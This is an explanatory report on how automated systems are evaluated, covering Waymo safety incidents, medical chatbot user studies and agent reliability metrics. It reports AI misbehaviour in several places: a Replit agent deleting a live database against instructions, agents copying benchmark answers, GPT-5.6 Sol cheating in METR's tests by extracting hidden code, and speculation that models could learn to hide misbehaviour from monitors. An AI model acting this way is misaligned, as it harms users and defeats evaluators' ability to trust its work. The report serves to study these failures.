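On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026.

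Eight months without a citation is encouraging but weak evidence that the problem is gone. Schools close for the summer, and the police can issue a citation only if someone or something records the violation. Waymo's statement also omits the number of encounters with stopped buses. By the rule of three, even 300 encounters without a violation would be consistent with a true violation rate of one in 100.

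### Why the crash rate did not show the problem

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds a few yards to the distance but no crash, so the incident very slightly improves the rate.

Even if one of the cars in Austin had hit a child, Waymo's crash statistics would hardly have changed. Its cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, where the benchmark predicts 93. An eighth crash would have lowered the reduction from 93% to 91%.

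The absence of injuries also doesn't show that passing a school bus is low-risk. Atlanta and Austin documented 25 violations in 2025 before the recall, none involving a collision. Even if each pass had an 11% chance of hitting a child, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in 25 passes. The true risk is probably much lower, since Waymo says the sensors that detect pedestrians were working throughout, but 25 passes without a collision are too few to show that.

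Another incident from the same month did add to the crash rate. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old ran out from between two stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), so the collision counts as an injury crash whether or not the car could have avoided it.

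A more direct measure would be the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which the car passes illegally. Austin's buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing their stop signs, so the district could measure human drivers the same way. If Waymo's cars illegally passed one stopped bus in 200 and human drivers passed one in 50, Waymo could claim to do better at this task, though the district could still reasonably ask for a lower rate.

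### Freeways

Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, because its cars have not driven enough on freeways to allow one there. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026, after cars drove into construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and later resumed the rides.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis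 from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

Waymo said the incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. The Los Angeles Times, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), noted that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling. Neither point contradicts the DMV's reason for acting, which was that a hazard had come back after Waymo tried to correct it.

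### Scenario coverage

Developers can test a car in many different situations to look for such hazards before anyone gets hurt. They first declare the car's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which they intend it to drive, such as certain cities, road types, speeds and weather. Waymo's figures come from five cities where snow matters little but stopped school buses are common.

Within that domain, developers compile a catalogue of scenarios. ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, describes how to do this for automated driving. Developers combine road layouts, the movements of other vehicles and problems such as glare or a slippery surface to identify the dangerous situations they can reasonably foresee. They then test whether the car avoids the crashes that a competent and careful human driver would avoid. With a catalogue, testers can state what they have covered, but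 someone still has to decide what counts as passing. A car that goes around a stopped school bus without touching anyone would pass a test that checks only for collisions.

ISO 21448, also from 2022, deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the design is inadequate for some situation or because people foreseeably misuse the system. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer looks for unknown hazardous scenarios through road tests, simulation and monitoring of cars in use, then tries to reduce the risk in those it finds.

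*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator built for this kind of search. It generates realistic traffic instead of replaying scenarios engineers wrote in advance. In about 6,000 runs, a simulated car using the planning software from Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed around four times per thousand miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. The researchers gave the software perfect information about its surroundings, so perception errors did not cause the crashes. This kind of search would find the school bus problem only if the simulator counted illegally passing a bus as a failure.

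The developer can never list every unknown scenario, but statisticians have a way to estimate how often new ones will turn up. Alan Turing devised it for codebreaking during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a developer records 10,000 encounters on the road, sorts them into types and finds that 120 types appeared exactly once. If N is the number of encounters and n₁ is the number of types seen once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is

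n₁/N = 120/10,000 = 1.2%

The reason is that if we remove one encounter at random from the 10,000 on record, its type will be missing from the other 9,999 only if it appeared once, which is true of 120 encounters. A fleet that has another 100,000 encounters should therefore expect about 1,200 of them to be of types not yet on the list.

The estimate depends on how the developer defines a type. If "vehicle stopped ahead" is one type, school buses count the same as delivery vans, and a strange encounter with a bus adds nothing to n₁. If the developer distinguishes the kind of vehicle, its lights, the direction of approach and whether a child is visible, the same record might contain 2,000 types seen once, and the estimate would rise to 20%. If the definitions were so fine that no two encounters matched, it would reach 100%. A sensible rule is to separate two situations when the car should act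 differently in them, but the developer has to know about that difference in advance.

The estimate also assumes that future encounters resemble past ones, an assumption that may fail when the fleet enters a new city or starts using freeways. Even when a type is on the list, the car may handle it badly. Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the Atlanta incident an "edge case". But Waymo's engineers had programmed the cars to take account of school buses. They missed that two of the car's rules would conflict in that situation.

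### Is a better average enough?

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, argues that a low crash rate is not enough to show that a vehicle is safe. He makes the case in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and, with the law professor William Widen, in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). One of his concerns is that an average can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in some region kill 100 people a year, including five children near school buses. If robotaxis would instead kill 50 people, including 20 children near school buses, total deaths would halve but deaths among those children would quadruple.

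Koopman also argues that a good record does not excuse negligent driving. A court would not forgive a bus driver for running a red light just because she had driven safely for 20 years. He thinks a company should likewise answer for each time its cars drive dangerously and fix any recurring defect, however safe the fleet is on average. He adds that claims about lives saved are premature until the cars have driven enough miles to measure their death rate.

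But if human drivers had covered Waymo's 271 million miles, there would probably have been hundreds more injury crashes, and the victims of those crashes matter as much as a child at a bus stop. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled the choice between deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers now and waiting years for much safer ones. In the model, deploying early generally prevented more harm. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, said that the public should judge these cars by data from millions of miles and not by a single viral video.

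This is a good argument against taking the whole fleet off the road, but a much weaker one for tolerating a particular defect, because Waymo can fix the defect and keep the benefit. Waymo says that its crash comparison does not establish whether the cars are "safe enough", and that it uses other methods to decide this before each software release. The average also can't justify driving on freeways, since it doesn't include freeway driving.

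The two considerations conflict when the only quick fix is to stop driving, as in Austin. According to Waymo's figures for the city, its cars have 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.25 for human drivers. If average human drivers had replaced the robotaxis during school hours, there would have been about one more injury crash for every 370,000 miles. Whether the pause was worth the extra crashes depends on how often the cars would have passed a stopped bus in those miles, and how likely each pass was to injure a child.

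## Medical chatbots: accurate models, and patients who did no better

Unlike a Waymo car, which does its own driving, a medical chatbot only gives advice. Whether the advice helps depends on the patient, who has to describe the symptoms, understand the reply and decide what to do. A test that gives written cases directly to the chatbot leaves out these steps.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave three large language models (LLMs) complete written medical cases, and the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. When members of the public consulted the same models about the same cases, they named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. People who used search engines or their own knowledge instead did better. One in six American adults asks a chatbot for health information at least once a month, according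 to a survey the researchers cite.

### The experiment

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that someone might face at home, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache. For each one, they agreed on the right next step from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and their combined lists became the answer key for the conditions.

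Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. 340 people used OpenAI's GPT-4o, 343 used Meta's Llama 3 and 314 used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The 301 people in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service's. Everyone imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, then said which service they needed and which conditions they had in mind. Each group gave 600 answers.

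| Model | Alone: names a relevant condition | Alone: picks the right service | With a user: mentions a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

In all three chatbot groups, people picked the right service less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The control group was clearly better at naming relevant conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, then about 47% of the control group did.

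The fall from 95% to under 35% may overstate what went wrong. An answer counted as right if any condition in it matched the key, so a longer list was more likely to be marked right. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked for all the relevant ones may well have listed more. The question about services had only one right answer, and accuracy on it fell less, from 56.3% to under 44.2%. That answer also decides whether a patient gets care in time, and the models on their own got it wrong nearly half the time. The comparison with the control group is more solid, because people in every group answered the same questions in the same form.

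### Where the information went missing

On average, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the scenario directly, but in about 69% of their conversations with people. People's final answers included a relevant condition only about half as often as the conversations did.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, though seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. The models also made mistakes. Two people described symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

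Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the accepted diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. A written test case gives the model a finished history, so much of the work of diagnosis is already done.

But even when a chatbot suggested the right condition, users often failed to pick it out. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of those suggestions were right. Of the conditions users listed at the end, 38.7% were right, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Users lost more accuracy at this step than in describing the symptoms, so a chatbot that asked better questions would solve only part of the problem.

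### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often test medical models on MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for a human. Yet the scores had almost no relation to how well people did with the same model on the same condition. In several cases, the model scored above 80% but its users' success rate was below 20%. MedQA may be a valid test of medical knowledge, but it has poor construct validity as a test of whether a chatbot helps patients, because its system boundary includes only the model and not the person using it.

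The researchers also repeated the test with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They instructed it to play a patient with no medical knowledge and had it consult each chatbot ten times about each scenario. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and picked the right service 57.3% of the time. Both rates were higher than those of the real participants.

A simulation that gives every chatbot too high a score could still be useful if its scores rose and fell with real people's scores. If a scenario that was ten points easier for simulated patients was also ten points easier for real people, a line through the results would have a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a service, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, which is no relationship. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model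 and scenario, they picked the right service either every time or never.

*MedRoundsQA* (2026) nevertheless recommends simulated patients as a cheap stage of testing before studies with people. It used a simulated patient to present 60 difficult cases, and resident doctors reached the right diagnosis in 48% of them, compared with 27% for the language models. Models do worse when they have to gather the information themselves, a weakness that exam questions miss. A developer could sensibly use such a test to reject a model, but a pass would be little evidence of how real patients would fare, at least if the simulation resembles the one Bean and colleagues tried.

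### Newer models

Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether patients would benefit. Later studies have tested parts of that question without repeating the experiment.

The most encouraging study is Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), in which 13,917 Fitbit users described their own symptoms to a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four asked the user questions before listing possible diagnoses. These four were on average 27.6% more accurate, with a list counted as accurate if its top five suggestions included the diagnosis the user reported getting from a healthcare provider. Across 517 cases, the chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of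 doctors who read the same conversations, although the doctors could not ask questions of their own.

This is good evidence that chatbots should interview people. Breda and colleagues attribute the poor results in the Oxford-led study largely to patients giving incomplete information, and interviewing addresses that. But they scored the chatbot's list, not the user's conclusion, so they could not detect when users failed to pick out the right suggestion. They also had no group without a chatbot.

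Other researchers have tested newer models without users, and the results depend heavily on the test. A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies, based on four cases with 16 variants each. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the basic version of the four cases. The models underestimated the urgency 17% of the time with the original prompt, which made them choose one of four letters. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when they kept the patient's words but required a letter.

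All the free-text answers marked as failures advised the patient to be seen the same day. They were marked wrong because the answer in the key was to go to the emergency department now. Of all the free-text answers, 60% made the urgency depend on something the patient should check or report. A real patient could have replied, but a single-message test can't score that.

Models can also be too cautious. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes a study of successive ChatGPT models, most of which recommended a medical evaluation even for symptoms that people could treat at home. Marvin Kopka, one of the researchers, said the results clearly showed that a newer model is not necessarily better at telling patients what they need to know.

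Some studies of users with medical training found much better results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 participants, students who had a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Students probably know better than most patients which details to pass on and which suggestions to take seriously. So the failure in the Oxford-led study does not extend to all chatbot users, which makes it hard to predict the result for a new group without testing them.

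### How a fallible checker can make people safer

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that testing a model alone can also make it look more dangerous than it is. His example is LabSafety Bench, which tests whether models recognise hazards in scientific laboratories. Its developers concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy, partly because none scored above 70% at identifying hazards. Radpour objects that a laboratory would use the model alongside a human researcher, so a hazard goes undetected only if both miss it.

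Suppose the researcher misses 10% of hazards and the AI misses 35%. If their errors are independent, both miss

0.10 × 0.35 = 3.5%

The AI would fail the benchmark, yet it would cut the number of missed hazards by almost two thirds.

Radpour's figures are projections of this kind, not measurements, and they rest on the assumption that failed when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program. He argues that the assumption is more reasonable here because a language model doesn't get tired or stop noticing a risk after months of routine. That is plausible for hazards people miss through fatigue, but less plausible for a hazard that is new to the researcher and missing from the model's training data.

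The figure that matters is how often the researcher misses a hazard that the AI has also missed. If errors are independent, it is still 10%. But if the researcher starts trusting the AI and checks less carefully, it might rise to 30%, and then the two together miss

0.30 × 0.35 = 10.5%

This is worse than the researcher working alone. The break-even point is 0.10/0.35, or about 29%. A benchmark can measure the 35%, but the other number can only come from a study of people working with the AI.

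Overlapping errors alone could not do this much damage. If the researcher checks as carefully as before and doesn't abandon correct judgements because of the AI's output, the pair cannot miss more than the 10% she would have missed anyway, so the AI can make things worse only by changing what she does. Radpour describes uncritical deference to wrong AI outputs as part of the most dangerous situation.

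There is evidence that doctors and medical students defer to language models. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects from an experiment with 46 doctors. They used a model to help with questions about skin conditions and did not know that some of its answers or citations were wrong. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a small trial using simulated emergencies, teams with a language model often deferred to it. In three of the 18 scenarios, all of those teams chose a wrong answer, while teams without the model generally did better.

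People can also trust the AI too little. If the researcher ignores half of the AI's correct warnings about hazards she has missed, the miss rate is

0.10 × (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5) ≈ 6.8%

which is about half the promised improvement. Many participants in the Oxford-led study were in a similar position, with a relevant condition on the screen that never reached their answer.

### What evaluation in context requires

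An evaluator who wants to know whether a chatbot makes patients safer therefore has to test people and chatbot together. The people should be like those who will use it, since results from medical students don't apply to the public. The evaluator also has to specify the setting, because "urgent primary care" is useful advice only where such a service exists. One chatbot in the Oxford-led study advised a participant in Britain to call Australia's emergency number.

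The evaluator should also score what people decide or, better, what happens to them, and not just the chatbot's outputs. Bean and colleagues scored people's decisions, but the illnesses were imaginary. People paid to play a patient may try less hard than real patients in pain, or think more clearly than frightened ones.

Finally, the evaluator needs to know what people would do without the chatbot. Without a control group, Bean and colleagues would have found only that chatbot users usually picked the wrong service, and might have blamed the chatbots for a problem people also have without them. *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation* made a similar comparison for eight questions about using the Australian health system. People with Microsoft's Copilot did better than people with Google search on two questions, and there was no clear difference on the other six.

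All this takes more money and work than running a benchmark, and the payments to participants are a small part of it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a language model cost of about four US cents per patient. At that price per question, the 236 MedQA questions would cost around $9 per model. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, about £2,900 in total, and also needed seven doctors, three pilot studies and eight weeks of data collection. A trial with real patients takes much more work. The primary care trial randomised 103 groups of clinicians and screened 17,626 patients to obtain 9,702 eligible consultations.

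In a statement from the Oxford Internet Institute, Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher on the Oxford-led study, compares such testing to the clinical trials required for new medicines. The comparison is apt, except that a drug stays the same after its trial. Bean and colleagues published their results 16 months after they finished collecting data, and OpenAI had released its GPT-5 models by then.

Repeating the experiment for a new model would cost less than starting from scratch. Paying a group of 300 people would cost about £700, and the scenarios and answer key are already public. But that means a newer model may have been trained on them, so doctors would probably have to write new ones.

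## AI agents: twelve reliability metrics and a safety score kept apart

An agent such as the retailer's refund system carries out its own decisions, so a mistake can cost money before anyone sees it, whereas a patient can ignore a chatbot's bad advice. Developers still tend to describe an agent by one figure, the share of test tasks it completes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve reliability metrics. One of its examples is a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A completion rate would count deleting the database and misnaming a folder each as one failed task.

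The researchers, all at Princeton University, looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge critical systems, and grouped their own metrics for AI agents under four headings. Consistency measures whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness measures whether it copes with rewording, technical faults and changed data formats. Predictability measures whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. Safety measures how often it breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

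Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" to cover all four, a broader meaning than the word has in engineering. They argue that engineers cannot yet apply the usual definition to agents, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure, what mix of tasks agents will face, or what conditions they will work under.

### The experiment

The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. In the second benchmark, τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds for a simulated customer. It succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the Princeton group used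 only the remaining 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times with the same wording. The researchers turned off the models' deliberate randomness where they could, but they say this may overstate how reliable the agents would be in ordinary use. They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. In another test, each call to a tool had a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a server error. The researchers also renamed data fields and changed how dates and times appeared. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

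### How the reliability metrics work

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers take the share p of a task's runs in which the agent succeeded and calculate

(2p − 1)²

The agent's score is the average over all tasks. If it completes a task in all five runs, p is 1 and the task scores 1. Four successes give p = 0.8 and a score of 0.36, and three give p = 0.6 and a score of 0.04. If the agent fails all five times, p is 0 and the task also scores 1, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent.

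The researchers intended this because they wanted a measure that did not depend on accuracy. They compare an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks with one that has a 60% chance of succeeding on each task. The first is easier to manage, since its owner can learn which tasks to give to someone else. But consistent behaviour can also be dangerous, as with the computer at the English chemical plant, which would have frozen the controls every time.

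The original version of this formula overestimated the variation between runs, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard. With five runs, any task with mixed results came out at 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the software raised to zero, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. The formula was corrected after four readers pointed out the mistake.

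Three other consistency metrics compare the kinds of action an agent takes, the order of those actions, and the resources it uses. The robustness metrics divide accuracy under changed conditions by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, while one that stays at 20% scores 1.

For predictability, let c be the agent's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and let y be 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The score is

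1 − the average of (c − y)²

Suppose a refund agent gets 70% of requests right and always reports 70% confidence. It has good *calibration*, meaning its confidence matches its success rate, but the retailer cannot tell which refunds to send to the clerk. This agent scores 0.79. Another agent with the same accuracy reports 95% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. It scores 0.97 because it also has good *discrimination*, the ability to separate its successes from its failures.

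The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is not part of it.

### What improved in newer models

The researchers conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The table compares three agents on the airline tasks, using figures from the *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages of Princeton University's dashboard.

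| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness | 0.979 | 0.922 | 0.973 |
| Predictability | 0.380 | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Share of tasks with a rule violation | 64.1% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Safety | 0.551 | 0.968 | 0.962 |

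Claude 3 Haiku failed four out of five tasks, but did so consistently, and its performance did not drop when tasks were reworded or faults occurred. Its overall reliability score is therefore 0.70, even though it broke a rule in nearly two thirds of its tasks.

Most of the gain in reliability from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 came from predictability. For a randomly chosen success and failure, GPT-5.2's confidence was higher for the success 57% of the time, little better than chance, compared with 72% for GPT-5.5. Across all the models, calibration improved noticeably and newer models broke fewer rules. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On GAIA, discrimination (how well confidence separates successes from failures) did not improve noticeably, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

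The gap between accuracy and reliability comes partly from how the two are measured. On the dashboard, which averages the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Weak agents get credit for failing consistently, and 12 of the 15 agents score above 0.9 on robustness, which leaves little room for improvement there. The six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable. The finding that agents remain inconsistent is better supported, because it doesn't depend on comparing slopes on two different scales.

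### The safety score

The researchers scored safety on the airline tasks by having GPT-4o check each task's record for broken rules. Under these rules, the agent must not change a booking without authority, refund the wrong amount, skip identity checks, expose another customer's data or let a customer persuade it to break the airline's policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations.

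GPT-4o also rated the severity of errors, and the researchers converted its ratings into weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high severity. If a task involves several violations, only the worst counts. The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average weight of those violations)

GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks, and these violations had an average weight of 0.6, so its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 ≈ 0.962.

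Now suppose that one agent commits a violation of the gravest kind in 1% of its tasks, and another commits one of the mildest kind in 4%. Their scores are

1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99

1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99

The scores are equal because the weights make the most severe violation only four times as bad as the least severe. For the retailer, a $5,000 payment to a fraudster costs 250 times as much as a $20 error. If the weights were proportional to these losses, the mild violation would weigh 0.004 and the second agent would score 0.99984. Aviation uses a much wider scale. The FAA tolerates minor failure conditions about a million times as often as catastrophic ones.

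Converting ratings to weights also involves choices. GPT-4o's instructions put wrong outputs at around 1.5 to 3 on a ten-point scale, exposed personal data at 6 to 8, and destroyed data at 8.5 to 10. The researchers give a medium weight to ratings above 5.5 and up to 8, so exposing a customer's personal data counts as much as two wrong outputs. Deleting one booking can get the same weight as wiping the whole database.

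Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model as the judge raises its own reliability concerns, and they want people to validate future safety metrics. The judge is also older than most of the models it assessed. If it misses a violation, the agent's score will be too high.

### Why the researchers kept safety separate

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because the worst violations are rare, and averaging would hide them. An agent might behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the other 1%. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint, so that gains elsewhere cannot offset any decline in it. Princeton University's *Methodology* adds that the safety score measures broken rules, while the others measure how well the agent does its task.

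Averaging safety into an overall score can hide frequent violations. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in most of its tasks, but its overall score would have fallen only from 0.70 to 0.66 if safety had counted for a quarter of it.

But the separate safety score is also an average. A company that required a score of at least 0.99 would accept an agent that commits one of the gravest violations in every hundred tasks. A limit on grave violations alone would be better, though the benchmark is too small to enforce a strict one. If an agent committed no grave violations in 130 runs (26 tasks, five runs each), its true rate could still be up to 2.3% by the rule of three, and repeated runs of the same task provide less information than new tasks.

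The researchers use "safety" to mean a limit on how much harm an agent does when it fails at a legitimate task. They exclude deliberate attacks and mismatches between an agent's goals and its user's. The system they evaluate includes the model, its tools and a simulated customer, but no clerk or bank, so the safety score would not reflect the retailer's $500 hold.

They also warn that developers could optimise the scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that a consistent, robust and well-calibrated agent might still pursue the wrong goal. A company might treat a good score as sufficient for launching an agent, when it should be only one requirement. These warnings matter because the researchers want companies to set minimum scores that an agent must reach before leaving its trial phase. In a comment to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Princeton University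 group offered its metrics as a framework for measuring reliability.

Rabanser and colleagues say that tests of this kind could have revealed the Replit agent's weakness before release. That is plausible, but only if the tests had given the agent a database it could delete, which an airline benchmark would not have done.

### When an agent cheats

The Princeton group also found that agents could get GAIA's answers. The test software stored each answer in a folder the agent could open, and in many cases agents went straight to a website that hosted a copy of the benchmark. The researchers blocked these routes because an agent that copies an answer gets the same mark as one that works it out.

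METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own, had more trouble with cheating when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

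METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depends on how METR counts such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
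|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model behaved identically in each case. METR had to judge whether an exploit is an acceptable way to complete a task, so its estimate of performance depended on a judgment about conduct. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for someone who wants work done as instructed, but it discards information for someone who wants to know what a model could achieve by ignoring its instructions.

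METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. Discarding the attempts left it with no data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art based partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

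The result also makes the drop in rule violations that the Princeton group found harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. If a future model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, when a judge scores safety from an agent's records, a better score can mean either fewer violations or better hidden ones.

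### From the laboratory to use

An older study of image classifiers gives reason to doubt that improving a reliability metric will also make an agent do better in use. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Stanford researchers evaluated more than 500 models that identified animal species, cancer in medical images or types of land use. They measured accuracy on familiar images and on slightly different ones, the ability to recognise unfamiliar images, calibration, and resistance to deliberate tampering.

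Almost every change to a model or its training improved only one of the five metrics. For example, adding edited copies of the training images made models better at handling slightly different images but did not clearly improve their calibration. CSET concludes that metrics nobody measured, including those for real-world performance, might not improve either. A gain in one laboratory metric therefore gives little reason to assume that a model will perform better in a hospital.

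Models that had first learned from a large, general set of data were the one exception. They did better on all the reliability metrics but were slightly less accurate on familiar images. Language models also get this kind of general training, so gains in their reliability may spread more widely than the study's other results suggest.

The Princeton results suggest that agents' reliability still depends heavily on the task. GPT-5.5 scores 0.84 for consistency on the airline tasks but only 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton University's dashboard page *Agent*. Rewording the instructions made little difference to most leading models on the airline tasks but made some do much worse on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas an agent searching the web can go off in the wrong direction. They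 used only one software setup per benchmark, and another might have produced different results.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the intended operating conditions, and evidence. The evidence is valid only while those conditions stay substantially the same. A company that changes the model, its instructions or its tools therefore has to retest whatever the change affects. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single part seems to have failed, as at the English chemical plant.

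The retailer could run the Princeton tests on its own past requests, with the agent connected to a copy of its order system. Five ordinary runs, five with paraphrased requests, one with faults and one with changed formats would make 12 runs per request, or 12,000 for its file of 1,000 requests. It could repeat the tests after each update. To find out how much money it would still lose, the retailer would also have to send some of the agent's wrong refunds to the clerk and count how many she approved.

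## AI safety benchmarks: what 210 of them measure

The Princeton group took its safety score from a benchmark designed to test customer service. Many other benchmarks are meant to test safety itself, and in 2026 researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Cornell University reviewed 210 of them. They concluded that these benchmarks do not adequately support claims that a system is safe to use.

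The reviewers searched conference papers and preprints for words such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" and "red teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), then kept the papers that introduced a benchmark. They classified the benchmarks in batches. New patterns stopped appearing after about 160 benchmarks, and the reviewers continued to 210 to make sure. A second reviewer checked each classification.

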